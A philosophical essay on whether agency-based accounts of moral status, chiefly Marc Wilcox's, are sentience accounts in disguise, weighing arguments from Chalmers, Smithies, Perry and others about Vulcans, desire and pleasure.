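# Agency accounts of moral status and the objection that they are sentience accounts in disguise

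## Moral status, sentience, agency and the objection

Moral status is the property of mattering morally for one's own sake. Philosophers who study it ask which beings have it and why. Those who think that animals matter usually base moral status on sentience, roughly the capacity to feel pleasure or suffering. This view is called the sentience account, or sentientism. Some philosophers instead hold an agency account, on which a being matters because of its agency, its capacity to act for reasons. But an agency account can cover exactly the same beings as a sentience account, and critics may then question how the two differ. In *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, Marc Wilcox (2020) raised this objection to his own account and tried to answer it.

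### Moral status and interests

Someone who wrecks a parked car wrongs its owner, not the car, whereas someone who beats a child wrongs the child. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) use contrasts of this kind to define moral status. A being has it if and only if moral agents have obligations about how they treat that being, and have those obligations for its sake. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives nearly the same definition. Some writers use "moral standing" or "moral considerability" for the same idea.

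People can have duties concerning a thing that lacks moral status, even though they don't owe those duties to the thing itself. Wilcox, for example, denies that forests and reefs have moral status but allows that people may have duties not to destroy them, either for the benefit of agents or because such things have aesthetic or other value of their own.

A being does not need to understand morality to have a claim on those who do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* distinguishes beings that can recognise moral claims from beings that can suffer moral wrongs. A newborn, for example, can be wronged but cannot yet recognise moral claims.

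Philosophers disagree about whether moral status comes in grades. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, distinguishes full moral status (mattering as much as ordinary humans do, and in the same way) from partial moral status (mattering for one's own sake to any extent). Wilcox argues in his doctoral thesis, *The Agency Account of Moral Status* (2017), that a being either has moral status or lacks it, although two beings that have it may have interests of very different strength. The disguise objection arises on either view, because it concerns what gives a being any moral status at all.

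Most accounts base moral status on interests. A being has an interest in something when that thing can make matters go better or worse for it. DeGrazia and Millum's fuller definition of moral status requires the obligations to rest on the being's interests, and they say a car lacks moral status because it has no interests. Wilcox accepts that a car has an interest in oil and a daffodil an interest in sunlight, but he calls these interests conditional. The car needs oil to run, and running does not matter to the car. For him, an interest is morally significant if satisfying it is good for its possessor for no further reason. So far the difference is mostly one of wording, since both sides agree that a being without interests of the right sort has no moral status. They disagree about what it takes to have such interests.

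### Sentience and consciousness

The word "sentience" causes a good deal of confusion here. Chalmers points out that writers use it for consciousness in general, for pleasant and unpleasant consciousness in particular, or for a sensitivity to stimuli that might involve no experience at all. A being has consciousness in the general sense, called phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that being. Much of this experience is neutral. For most people, looking at a grey wall is neither good nor bad.

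Wilcox, like DeGrazia and Millum, uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for affective feelings, which are pleasant or unpleasant experiences. These feelings need not be dramatic or come from the senses. Wilcox lists pride, loneliness, thirst and relief alongside pleasure and pain, and he says in his thesis that a being capable only of mild disappointment and relief would still be sentient.

On this usage every sentient being is phenomenally conscious, but a conscious being might not be sentient. Chalmers imagines what he calls philosophical Vulcans, after the cool-headed species in *Star Trek*. They perceive, think and act consciously but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. Shelly Kagan has an even thinner case, which van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, repeats: a creature that now and then experiences blue and has no other experiences whatever.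 Both creatures are conscious, and neither is sentient in Wilcox's sense. (Van der Deijl himself uses "sentient" to mean phenomenally conscious, so what he calls sentientism is a wider view than the one that DeGrazia and Millum defend under much the same description.)

### Agency, autonomy and responsibility

Wilcox defines an agent as a being capable of intentional action, which he explains as acting on motivating reasons. A motivating reason consists of a desire and a belief, or at least states that function like them. For example, a woman goes to the fruit bowl because she wants the taste of an apple and believes that there are apples in the bowl. Her desire motivates her to act, and her belief directs the action. If she wants the taste only for its own sake, her desire is what philosophers call a final desire. A fruit grower who wants to taste his cherries only to find out whether they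 are ready for sale has an instrumental desire.

This notion is much less demanding than what many philosophers mean by agency. It does not require deliberation. People make tea without weighing up the available methods, and as Wilcox observes, nobody concludes that they do so for no reason. It does not require bodily movement either. A person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, can still do mental arithmetic or try to remember a friend's birthday, and do so for a reason.

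Above all, agency does not require autonomy. "Autonomy" has at least five senses in the literature, by the thesis's count, including getting by without help and acting in line with one's true self. Every agent is trivially autonomous in one very weak sense, that of responding to reasons. The dispute concerns the strong sense, the ability to step back from one's reasons and endorse or reject them. Wilcox illustrates the difference with the example of Jane. Evil philosophers of mind drug her in her sleep and permanently destroy her capacity for this kind of reflection, leaving everything else as it was. Jane can no longer ask herself whether her desires are worth acting on, but she still has them and acts on them in light of her beliefs, so she is still an agent even though she is no longer autonomous in the strong sense.

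Jane has also lost her moral responsibility. Wilcox thinks that being answerable for acting on a reason requires being able to judge whether it was a good reason, and Jane can no longer do that. The same would apply to a dog that takes a sandwich. If the dog wanted the sandwich and had some representation of where it was, it acted intentionally, but that doesn't make it blameworthy.

### Whom an account covers, and why

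A condition is sufficient for moral status if every being that meets it has moral status, and necessary if no being has moral status without meeting it. DeGrazia and Millum hold that being a person, by which they mean having some understanding of one's own life as a story that continues through time, is sufficient for moral status. They deny that it is necessary, because newborns are not persons in this sense and surely matter. They think sentience is both necessary and sufficient, because only sentient beings have interests and there is no good ground for ignoring the interests of any being that has them. Chalmers agrees that the capacity to feel pleasure or pain is sufficient but denies that it is necessary, because he thinks a Vulcan that can feel neither also has moral status.

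A necessary and sufficient condition for moral status identifies exactly which beings matter, but stating the condition does not by itself explain why they matter.

Suppose a ferry company cancels the last crossing of the day, and the people stranded on the quay are exactly those who have paid the fare. One employee thinks the company owes them something because they have paid. Another thinks it owes them something because it has stranded them. The two employees would list the same people, but for different reasons. The difference can matter in practice, because payment suggests a refund while being stranded suggests a bed for the night. The comparison is imperfect, because on another evening a child with a free pass might be on the quay, and then the lists would differ. Wilcox maintains that nothing *could* have sentience without agency, or agency without sentience, and it is harder to say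 whether two reasons can remain distinct under that condition.

Even sentientists, who agree that all and only sentient beings have moral status, disagree about why. Van der Deijl sets out three possible explanations. The first is that consciousness is valuable to whoever has it. The second is that consciousness gives its possessor the capacity for welfare. The third, which is his own view, is that consciousness gives its possessor a level of welfare, which may be high, low or zero. He thinks only the third supports the sentientist claim.

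Wilcox makes the same kind of complaint about sentientism. In the thesis he accepts that the sentience account picks out the right beings, but he doubts that they matter *because* they are sentient. He suggests that when people are asked why humans matter, they mention desires, plans, relationships and autonomy more often than the bare ability to have pleasant and unpleasant experiences.

### The difficulty for agency accounts

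An agency theorist has to decide how much agency moral status requires. Kant set a demanding standard, holding that only rational beings are ends in themselves. On the usual reading, this excludes animals, infants and some other humans. Kant thought it wrong for a man to shoot his dog once it was too old to work, but only because the man damages in himself the humanity he owes to other people, not because he has a duty to the dog. Many readers find that hard to accept. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a person beating a wild bird to death in complete secrecy, where nobody owns the bird and nobody will ever be upset about the beating. The beating is still plainly wrong, and the obvious explanation is that it wrongs the bird.

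Agency accounts can include more animals by requiring less agency. If acting on desires and beliefs is enough, without reflecting on them, then the dog and the bird very probably qualify. But some simple animal might feel pain and still be unable to act for reasons. An account that makes agency necessary for moral status would exclude that animal and imply that hurting it wrongs nobody. Wilcox says that an account would be highly implausible if it failed to accommodate sentient animals, or at least to explain away the strong intuition that they matter.

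Some accounts avoid the disguise objection because they do not make agency the sole basis of moral status. Delon, in *Agential value*, treats agency as an additional source of moral status, sufficient by itself and possible without sentience. His view differs from sentientism because it may grant moral status to agents that feel nothing. Natalie Thomas, as Wilcox reports her, holds that self-awareness and sentience, which she thinks always occur together, confer moral status, and that agency then entitles an animal to certain freedoms. Jeff Sebo argues that animal agents have important rights but leaves open whether beings without agency might matter too.

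Wilcox wants agency to be the sole basis of moral status, so his account must not leave out any sentient animal. To meet this requirement, he proposes the Co-Extension Thesis, the claim that all and only sentient beings are agents. If the thesis is true, his account grants moral status to exactly the same beings as a sentience account, which makes it less novel.

### The disguise objection

According to the agency account, a being has moral status if and only if it is an agent. According to the Co-Extension Thesis, a being is an agent if and only if it is sentient. Together, these claims assign moral status to exactly the same beings as a sentience account. The objection is that the agency account has this attractive coverage, and a plausible explanation of why agency should be necessary for moral status, only because of sentience. If so, it is "a Sentience Account in all but name", as Wilcox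 phrases the charge against himself, and not an alternative to sentientism.

The objection is about the originality of agency accounts, and a sentientist can raise it without thinking that these accounts give moral status to the wrong beings. The objection also combines several charges, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

There is the charge that the two accounts cover the same beings. Wilcox admits this; indeed he advertises it. What is open is whether the Co-Extension Thesis is true, which is the business of *Does every being that feels also act for reasons?* and *Can there be agents that feel nothing, and would they matter?* If it is true, one still has to ask whether sameness of coverage makes two accounts the same account, and that comes under *Can two accounts that cover the same beings give different reasons?*

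A different charge is that the argument for agency secretly relies on sentience. Wilcox describes an argument that would deserve this charge, in which only sentient beings have morally significant interests, and sentient beings and agents are the same beings, so only agents have moral status. He says that he does not argue this way and starts from final desires instead. A critic might reply that when Wilcox explains why oil does not matter to a car, he appeals to the fact that cars have no subjective experience of the world, which sounds much like what a sentientist would say. DeGrazia and Millum think that to desire something is partly to be disposed to feel satisfaction on getting it and frustration on missing it. If they are right, an argument that starts from desires involves feelings from the first step. The section *The sentientist view that agency adds no explanation* examines this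 charge, after Wilcox's argument has been presented.

Finally, a critic can object that agency adds nothing to the explanation. Even if Wilcox never mentions sentience in his premises, sentience might already explain everything he wants agency to explain. But why a being matters at all is a different question from what others owe it. On Thomas's view, agency helps to explain why people should leave animals free to act, while sentience and self-awareness explain why the animals matter. So an agency theorist could show that agency explains a particular duty without showing that it explains moral status. *Do the two accounts require different treatment?* covers the duties, and *Why sentience accounts seem right, and which view can explain it* covers which view better explains why sentient beings seem to matter.

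## The account on which agency grounds moral status and every agent is sentient

In his thesis, Wilcox works out what a good account of moral status should do, finds that the best-known accounts fall short, and proposes agency as the property that comes closest. His later reply to the disguise objection depends on what he expects an account to explain.

### What a good account would do

Wilcox thinks that whatever gives a being moral status should also explain the main ways of wronging it. Kant, for example, thought that people matter because they are autonomous, and it follows fairly directly that undermining someone's autonomy is wrong, at least when nothing weightier is at stake. Peter Singer, the best-known defender of the sentience account, thinks that beings matter because they can suffer, which leads just as directly to a duty not to make them suffer. Wilcox does not expect the basis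 of moral status to yield a whole moral theory, since whether an act is wrong all things considered also depends on factors such as its consequences and how the people involved are related.

He also wants a single condition, necessary and sufficient, that covers everyone who plausibly matters. His reason emerges from his criticism of Tom Regan, who held that being "the subject of a life" is sufficient for moral status. A subject of a life has beliefs, desires, memory, a sense of its own future and several other capacities. Some simple animals feel pain but lack one or more of these. Regan could let them in by adding that sentience is sufficient too. But every subject of a life is sentient, so the new condition would cover everyone whom the old one covered, and the old one would have no work left to do. Wilcox calls this the redundancy problem. (It becomes awkward for him later, because by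 2020 he holds that every agent is sentient, and a sentientist can ask which of *those* two conditions is idle.)

Finally, besides accommodating sentient animals, an account should exclude things that have no morally significant interests. Wilcox thinks Christine Korsgaard's version of Kantian ethics fails to do this. She argues that animals matter because they pursue what is good for them, but she allows that plants do too, and he thinks this commits her to giving plants moral status.

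The sentience account does well at identifying which beings have moral status. It also explains why assault is wrong, since assault nearly always hurts. Wilcox objects that it does not explain why it is wrong to take away someone's liberty, which can be among the worst things one person does to another. A sentientist might reply that captivity stops captives from pursuing their desires. But if captivity is wrong because it thwarts desires, Wilcox responds, then locking up a being with desires but no feelings would wrong it too. Yet according to the sentientist, this being has no moral status, and by definition nobody can wrong a being without moral status. The sentientist could say that captivity wrongs only beings with both desires and sentience, but then it is unclear why sentience alone should ground moral status.

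A sentientist can also reject the original demand by holding that one property makes a being matter and others determine what people owe it, much as being a patient entitles someone to a doctor's care while the illness determines the treatment. Wilcox grants that such a view is possible but thinks an account in which one property does both would be better. This is a preference for simplicity, and how much weight it deserves is debatable.

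### Why agency is enough

The Co-Extension Thesis, which gives his account the coverage he wants, holds that the mental capacities a being needs to be sentient are enough to make it an agent, and that the capacities it needs to be an agent are enough to make it sentient.

Wilcox's argument that agency is sufficient for moral status does not depend on the claim that agency grounds moral status or the claim that every agent is sentient. Agents have desires, or states that play the same role, since otherwise nothing would move them to act. Other people's actions will satisfy some of these desires and frustrate others. At least some of this satisfaction is good for the agent, and at least some of the frustration is bad. So an agent's life can go better or worse, and unless there is a reason to disregard how it goes, agents matter morally.

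In a footnote, Wilcox limits the harm to the frustration of final desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. If a woman wants a bus ticket only to visit her sister, and the sister turns up at her door, the closed ticket office does not harm her. The restricted premise is plausible, but Wilcox assumes it without argument. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse, would say that frustration is bad only when it feels bad or leads to something that does.

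The argument so far shows that agents matter to some extent. As Wilcox admits, this is hardly surprising if all agents are sentient anyway. He therefore tries to show that agency gives a being something close to full moral status. In the thesis he takes the central marks of this status to be duties not to kill its possessor, hurt it or restrict its liberty, and he derives all of them from agency. (Other duties can outweigh them.)

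Killing is the easiest case, because an agent wants to do things and death prevents it from doing them. This is true even if the agent has no long-range plans or any idea of death. A cow wants to eat grass, as far as anyone can tell for its own sake and not to stay alive, so death deprives her of something she wants. Wilcox makes an exception for desires that death would satisfy. If a being's only desire were for an absence of pain, death would not harm it in this way.

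More surprisingly, Wilcox thinks that hurting people is wrong, at bottom, because it means treating them in a way they do not want, though he doesn't deny that pain is unpleasant. He relies on the attitudinal account of pleasure, according to which an experience is pleasant because its subject has a favourable attitude to it, usually a desire for it. Similarly, he holds in the thesis that unpleasant feelings simply are the frustration of certain final desires, such as a desire not to have the sensations that come with a broken bone. He thinks an insult upsets one person but not a thick-skinned one because they want different things. Many people would say instead that they want a pain to stop because of how it feels. If they are right, this part of his case fails, although the argument about killing might survive.

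In practice, the duty not to restrict liberty separates him most clearly from sentientists. *Do the two accounts require different treatment?* discusses this duty.

Someone might accept that agents have these interests and still think that in adult humans they come from autonomy. Wilcox replies with an argument adapted from Sebo, in which Jane loses her autonomy overnight but not her agency. It would still be wrong to kill Jane, hurt her or lock her up, and the reasons seem to be the same as they were the day before. Some of her interests have weakened or disappeared. For instance, she can no longer give informed consent, so a doctor does not wrong her by failing to obtain it. But her interests in staying alive, avoiding pain and being free are of the same kind as before. Wilcox concludes that these interests rested on her agency all along, and that the same is true of other adults.

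Jane's case is quite persuasive against the view that autonomy grounds moral status, but it is no evidence against the view that sentience does, because Jane keeps both her feelings and her agency. To decide between sentience and agency, we would need someone who had lost one and kept the other, and if the Co-Extension Thesis is true, there could be no such person.

### Why nothing less than agency will do

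The argument that agency is *necessary* starts from the shared premise that a being without morally significant interests has no moral status. A sentientist would say that cars and daffodils lack such interests because they lack feelings. Wilcox agrees that they feel nothing, but he emphasizes that they lack desires.

Suppose somebody gives a chocolate cake to a person who has no desire for it, for any feature of it, or for anything it would help him get. Wilcox thinks the person will be indifferent to having the cake and that it will not affect his well-being. A being with no desires at all would be in the same position with everything. Nothing anyone did to it would be good or bad for it, so it would have no interests of the kind that moral status requires.

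Wilcox claims that a being needs at least one final desire before anything can be good for it, but that its good may then include things it has never wanted. Giving up smoking can be good for a smoker who has no wish to stop, but he thinks it could not be good for a smoker who had no desires at all. He also does not think that everything good for a being must be an experience.

The cake example is less decisive than it first appears. If he tried a slice out of politeness and enjoyed it, the cake would have done him some good, whatever he had wanted beforehand. Wilcox could reply that enjoying the taste involves wanting it while eating, but this reply works only if the attitudinal account is true, or at least if pleasure always comes with some desire.

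To get from desires to agency, Wilcox adds that only agents have final desires. He draws this from the Co-Extension Thesis, but he needs only its claim that any being with desires can act on some of them. A creature that had desires but could not act on any of them would be a counterexample, because it would have interests without being an agent. *Does every being that feels also act for reasons?* considers whether such a creature could exist. Wilcox finds it difficult to imagine final desires without agency, or agency without final desires.

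### The reply to the disguise objection

Part of Wilcox's answer to the disguise objection is that sentience and agency are "two sides of the same coin", because both rest on the same more basic capacities, most importantly desires. If he is right, the fact that agency never occurs without sentience doesn't show that sentience alone explains moral status. One could equally infer that agency alone explains it, because sentience never occurs without agency. This removes one reason for favouring sentientism but doesn't yet favour the agency account.

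He concedes, however, that he would deserve the objection if he derived the need for agency from the need for sentience. Wilcox accepts the premises of that argument but disowns it as a defence of his account, because in it sentience explains why beings have interests and agency merely comes along with it. His own argument takes a different route:

1. Only beings with final desires have morally significant interests.
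2. Only agents have final desires.
3. So only agents have morally significant interests, and only agents have moral status.

Neither premise mentions sentience. Final desires are also much more closely connected to agency than feelings are, since on his view every motivating reason ultimately depends on something the agent wants for its own sake. He infers that agency is morally significant in its own right, not because of sentience.

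The two routes are hard to separate in the paper. Wilcox says that a being without sentience cannot be affected by the world, and then uses the attitudinal account to argue that any being that can be affected must have final desires. Taken alone, this would be the disowned argument with an extra step. The chocolate cake example is meant to show more directly that a being without desires has nothing at stake, so Wilcox's case depends heavily on it. *Can two accounts that cover the same beings give different reasons?* tests whether the second route is independent.

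Wilcox also replies that his account yields duties that sentience cannot easily explain, above all a duty to let beings make their own choices even when interfering would not harm them. He argues that the account can also explain away the appeal of sentientism. If sentience and agency always occur together, people who go by sentience will always be right about which beings matter, and they would naturally suppose that sentience is the reason. In the thesis he similarly explains the appeal of views that base moral status on autonomy or on being the subject of a life. He thinks each picks out a feature of agency or something closely connected with it.

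Wilcox's reply conflates two conclusions. In places he claims only that agency is a defensible alternative explanation, and that it is connected with moral status at least as deeply as sentience is. But he ends by claiming that agency, *not* sentience, underpins moral status. The argument from final desires could establish the weaker conclusion. The stronger one requires a reason to prefer his explanation to the sentientist's, and in his reply only the additional duties and the explanation of sentientism's appeal seem able to provide one.

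### How the view changed between 2017 and 2020

In the abstract of the thesis, Wilcox claims only that sentient beings necessarily have agency. He had not yet added the converse, that every agent is sentient, and in the body of the thesis he explicitly declines to argue for it. He does not want to rule out purely rational agents that feel nothing, such as angels as Kant conceived them. He already thought that all known agents were sentient and all known sentient beings were agents, probably because of the laws of nature, but something can be contrary to those laws and still be possible in principle. Since he also held that agency requires phenomenal consciousness, his angels would presumably be conscious, rather like Chalmers's Vulcans. As agents, they would have moral status.

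In the 2020 paper, Wilcox claims that the capacities required for agency entail sentience. He argues that even a disembodied agent that wanted only to solve sums mentally would take pleasure in solving them, and so would be sentient.

The earlier version already included every sentient animal, because sentience entails agency. The stronger claim, that every agent is also sentient, ensures that the account includes nothing else. Many people doubt that anything could matter to a being that never feels anything, and anyone who grants such beings moral status has to answer that doubt. Delon takes this on, accepting that even robots without sentience could have moral status if they were agents, but Wilcox no longer needs to. Wilcox's explanation of sentientism's appeal also improves, because on his account sentientists are now right about which beings lack moral status as well as which have it.

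But the stronger claim, that every agent is sentient, also makes the disguise objection a serious one. While unfeeling agents were still considered possible, the two accounts differed on their moral status, so it would have been hard to argue that one was merely the other in disguise. In discussing objections at the end of his thesis, Wilcox considers whether autonomous agents deserve a higher status than other agents. By 2020, the disguise objection had become the main problem for the account.

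Wilcox also loses an argument by making this change. In the thesis, he challenged the sentientist to explain how captivity could wrong a being with desires but no feelings. If every being with final desires is sentient, no such being is possible. A sentientist can then say that captives matter because they are sentient and that captivity is wrong because it thwarts their desires. Wilcox can still object that it would be simpler to explain both with one property, but this is a much milder criticism.

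To show that sentience entails agency, Wilcox needs the claim that a being must have desires in order to feel pleasure. He has more to prove when he argues that agency entails sentience, because he must show both that every agent has a final desire and that satisfying a final desire brings pleasure. Even if nobody can enjoy a cherry without wanting the taste, it doesn't follow that everybody who gets what they want is pleased. And because the claim that agents must be sentient is about all possible agents, observing existing animals cannot settle it. Wilcox suggests that sentient beings might still have desires for some other reason if the attitudinal account is false, but he offers no similar fallback for the claim that agents must be sentient.

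His arguments that agency is necessary and sufficient for moral status do not depend on that claim. If it is false, he could return to the view in the thesis, which covers every sentient animal and would also cover Kant's angels if there were any. The agency and sentience accounts would then no longer cover all the same possible beings, so the simplest form of the disguise objection would no longer apply. It would be far worse for him if some sentient beings were not agents, because he would have to say that they have no moral status, however much they suffer.

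## The sentientist view that agency adds no explanation

Sentientists can agree with Wilcox about which beings matter and still think he picks the wrong feature to explain why they matter. Their case starts with suffering. Jeremy Bentham advised asking whether a creature can suffer, rather than whether it can reason or talk. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, quotes Singer's similar claim that sentience is "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others".

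Suppose a woman wakes with toothache. The pain is bad for her as soon as she feels it, before she has thought of a painkiller or a dentist, and it would be no better if she could do nothing about it. Her agency affects how she can respond to the pain but doesn't seem to make it bad. Wilcox would answer that the sensation is unpleasant because the woman wants it to stop.

A case from David Lewis challenges that answer. Lewis imagined a madman whose pain gives him no motivation to relieve it. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, thinks the pain is surely still bad for him. The madman presumably acts on many other desires, so he is not a counterexample to the Co-Extension Thesis. But if his pain is bad for him, its badness does not come from a desire that moves him to act. Wilcox could reply that a pain he has no wish to be rid of is not really unpleasant. Some readers will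 accept that, but others will think we want to be rid of pain because it is unpleasant, rather than the reverse.

Delon, who is not a sentientist himself, summarises a more general argument for sentientism: moral status protects interests, a being has interests only if things can go well or badly from its own point of view, and only sentient beings have a point of view. *Speciesism & Sentientism* similarly argues that some non-human beings clearly have interests but that no non-conscious ones clearly do. This is a good reason to favour dogs over plants, but it gives little reason to favour sentience over agency, because the agents in Wilcox's account are conscious too. Kammerer also argues, in *Ethics without sentience*, that if materialism about the mind is true, consciousness probably doesn't have the moral importance it appears to have.

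### Perry's redundancy argument

In *Why Sentience Should be the Only Basis of Moral Status* (2024), Matthew Perry argues against pluralists, who add capacities such as agency, empathy or sociality to sentience as bases of moral status. He objects that once a theory includes sentience, the other bases are redundant, and that sentience alone explains more. Mogensen (2025) defends a pluralist view in *Once More, Without Feeling*, on which either welfare or autonomy can give a being moral standing, and autonomy can do so even in a being with no welfare.

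He sets out the argument in detail in his doctoral thesis, *Dignity Beyond the Human* (2023), where he writes of "dignity", the status of a being with rights and intrinsic worth. He thinks this status comes from the capacity to value, which a being has if its experiences matter to it. That is very close to sentience in Wilcox's sense. Perry also relies on a distinction between primitive and derivative ideas. A theory has to take its primitive ideas as basic, so each one is a cost, whereas whatever the theory can derive from them comes free. Applied to agency, his argument runs roughly as follows:

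1. The capacity to value is valuable in its own right and gives its possessor moral status.
2. Agency is valuable to agents because it helps them to get and do the things they value.
3. So the capacity to value already explains why agency is valuable.
4. A theory should not add a new basic source of moral status if one it already has can do the same explanatory work.
5. So agency is not a further basis of moral status.

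Premise 2 is the controversial one. People often think they should let a smoker smoke even though it is bad for him, which suggests that his agency is valuable apart from anything it gets him. Perry replies that they defer to the smoker because his agency is valuable *to him*, as a means of living in the way he finds worthwhile. He also suspects that agents readily believe in the intrinsic value of a capacity they happen to have and use all the time. His reply is plausible when agency serves a person's aims. It is less clear what he should say about someone who chooses badly and doesn't much care about choosing, but whom it still seems wrong to overrule.

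### Whether the argument reaches an agency-only view

Perry uses a more demanding notion of agency than Wilcox does, one that requires the ability to reason in complex ways and to govern one's actions by principles. In his example, a man exercises agency if he eats a sandwich because he judges it nutritious, but not if he simply sees it and gobbles it up. Wilcox would say that the man acts for reasons in both cases, as does the dog that took the sandwich.

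A bigger problem is that the argument assumes a theory that already has sentience as a basis and adds agency to it. Wilcox's theory has only one basis, so it is just as economical as Perry's. It also avoids Perry's complaint that pluralists have no common measure for comparing a harm to a dog with a harm to a human if the two have different kinds of moral status. Wilcox could even argue that sentience is the redundant basis, if agency is basic and an experience is pleasant only because its subject wants it.

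Wilcox's redundancy argument against Regan does not favour either side. It worked because sentience covers more beings than Regan's condition does. If sentience and agency always occur together, they cover the same beings. Perry's test suits this dispute better, because one capacity might explain the value of another even if no being could have only one of them.

That test favours sentience only if the capacity to value can explain something that agency cannot. Perry argues that people value food, sex and shelter without ever having chosen to, so choice cannot be the source of all value. This is a fair point against Kantians who trace value to rational choice, but Wilcox requires only that a being want food, not that it choose to want it. Perry also imagines a being like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, that follows moral principles but has no desires, motivation or emotions,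 and he thinks it would have no dignity. Wilcox can agree, since a being with neither desires nor anything that works like them is not an agent on his definition.

The sentientist can make a stronger case by applying Premise 2 to Wilcox's thinner notion of agency. Suppose a thirsty dog walks to its bowl. Its ability to walk there is valuable to it only because it wants the water. The desire therefore seems to make the water matter, while the ability to act merely helps the dog get it. Wilcox's chocolate cake example suggests the same thing, because the man in it is able to eat the cake and lacks only the desire to.

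This objection seems better than either of Perry's, but by itself it makes *desire*, not sentience, the basis of moral status. The sentientist still has to show that desires matter only because of feelings.

### The Vulcans

Vulcans are a natural test of that claim, because they have conscious goals but never feel pleased or displeased about anything. A Vulcan might work for decades to advance science because it wants to, without enjoying any of it. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to avoid an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five of them to save one ordinary human.

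He supports this with an argument about people whose pleasures and pains are all very faint. If they matter about as much as everyone else, it is odd that losing the last trace of feeling should make such a large difference. If they matter far less, then it seems that actual people with a narrow emotional range matter less than their neighbours, which Chalmers finds obviously false. A sentientist would probably accept the sharp cut-off, since any account on which moral status is all or nothing must have one somewhere. It is still uncomfortable that so much depends on a barely noticeable feeling.

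Smithies denies that Vulcans have moral status and thinks the intuition in their favour is unreliable, because it is easy to picture someone like Mr Spock, who is reserved but has feelings. A true Vulcan could not feel even the gladness that a rider under a powerful anaesthetic could feel at having survived a motorcycle crash. Smithies also suspects that people confuse moral status with other kinds of moral significance. For example, it would be monstrous to flatten a rainforest to shorten a commute, even though the rainforest has no moral status.

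In reply, Chalmers stipulates that the Vulcan's death affects nobody else who matters, and still finds killing the Vulcan just about as bad. This rules out the explanation that the killing is wrong because of its effects on others. Smithies could still give another explanation, because he allows that a conscious life may have a value of its own, as a beautiful landscape might, without being good *for* whoever lives it.

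### Whether desires matter without feelings

Smithies's positive argument provides the best support for the charge that Wilcox secretly relies on sentience. It starts from a view close to Wilcox's own. Following Peter Railton, Smithies holds that nothing can be good for a being that is indifferent to everything. More exactly, a being has a welfare only if it has intrinsic desires, or other attitudes for or against things, that give it *justifying* reasons, which are considerations in favour of acting. He then adds that these attitudes can justify action only by disposing the being to feel pleasure or displeasure. A Vulcan's goals may move it to act, but on this view they do not give it a welfare.

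Warren Quinn's example of Radioman illustrates the added step. Radioman is disposed to turn on radios, but not to hear the news or get any pleasure from it. Smithies thinks Radioman has no good reason to turn them on and doesn't really want to. Chalmers thinks he has a weak reason, and that Vulcans are in a much better position because a Vulcan scientist believes that science is important. According to Smithies, such a belief only passes on justification it gets from elsewhere. Chalmers responds that one could say the same of beliefs about mathematics, where most philosophers suppose that justification can stop at some basic belief or intuition.

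Radioman is a problem for Wilcox whoever is right about the Vulcan scientist, because Wilcox counts states that merely function like desires as parts of motivating reasons. It is hard to believe that Radioman's life goes better each time he turns on another radio. Wilcox could say that Radioman has no final desire to turn on radios because doing so gives him no pleasure. But then he would be using feelings to separate the desires that matter from those that don't, and critics would be right that his account relies on sentience. He would do better to find some other difference, perhaps that Radioman does not see turning on a radio as worthwhile in any way. That would bring his view closer to Chalmers's, but simple animals might not be able to see anything as worthwhile.

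Smithies and Wilcox disagree more deeply about whether pleasure should be explained in terms of desire or desire in terms of pleasure. Both think pleasure is an attitude, since one is always pleased *about* something. For Wilcox, this attitude is usually a desire. For Smithies, it is a feeling, and to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when one imagines it. If Smithies is right, Wilcox's argument from final desires was already about feelings. DeGrazia and Millum's view of desire has much the same consequence. If Wilcox is right, sentientists have been relying on desires without acknowledging it.

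Chalmers cites neuroscientific evidence of separate systems for wanting and liking, each of which can operate without the other. On a simple reading, this seems to be a problem for both theories, but neither Wilcox nor Smithies has to identify desire or pleasure with what those systems do.

### Which kind of consciousness matters

Sentientists thus disagree about Vulcans. Narrow sentientism is the view that all and only beings capable of pleasant or unpleasant feelings have moral status. Smithies defends this view, which is what Wilcox means by the sentience account. On broad sentientism, any kind of consciousness is enough. (Chalmers used to call these views "narrow" and "broad" but now prefers "affective" and "consciousness" sentientism.) Luke Roelofs has proposed a view in between, motivational sentientism, on which moral status depends on the kind of consciousness that can motivate its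 subject to act.

Broad sentientism has to include some creatures that seem poor candidates for moral status. Smithies describes the Blob, an alien that drifts on the ocean floor. It has sensations and a few simple thoughts, such as the thought that something is red, but it is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. He cannot see how anybody could benefit or harm it. Chalmers considers an even simpler blob that only has occasional experiences of brightness. He is somewhat inclined to grant it partial moral status, but he is far less sure about it than about Vulcans. He suggests that Vulcans matter because of their conscious thought and conscious *agency*.

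Roelofs can deny that the Blob has moral status, because none of its experiences motivates it. The status of Vulcans is less settled. As Smithies reports the view, Roelofs argues that only consciousness can rationally motivate action but doesn't commit to which kinds of consciousness can. If a Vulcan's conscious judgement that science is important can motivate its research, the Vulcan has moral status.

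Chalmers prefers this view to narrow sentientism but worries that it still excludes too much. He imagines pure thinkers, who have rich thoughts about mathematics and philosophy but no senses, feelings or motivation to act. He thinks killing one would be a very serious wrong. One could reply that working through a proof is an action, and presumably one the thinker wants to perform. Wilcox would agree that it is an action, since he counts mental arithmetic as one. Chalmers concedes that it isn't clear whether a mind could think without any desire to think, so the pure thinkers are weaker evidence against Roelofs than they might seem.

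### Van der Deijl's argument from levels of welfare

Van der Deijl defends broad sentientism on different grounds. He argues for his own explanation, based on levels of welfare, by criticizing its two rivals.

Van der Deijl argues against the idea that consciousness matters because it is valuable to whoever has it. He imagines Constanze, whose illness has left her experiences with a total value of exactly zero for her. Others would clearly wrong her by withholding a cure they could easily give her, even though her consciousness is not valuable to her. The same is true of Peaks, whose wonderful and horrendous experiences exactly cancel out.

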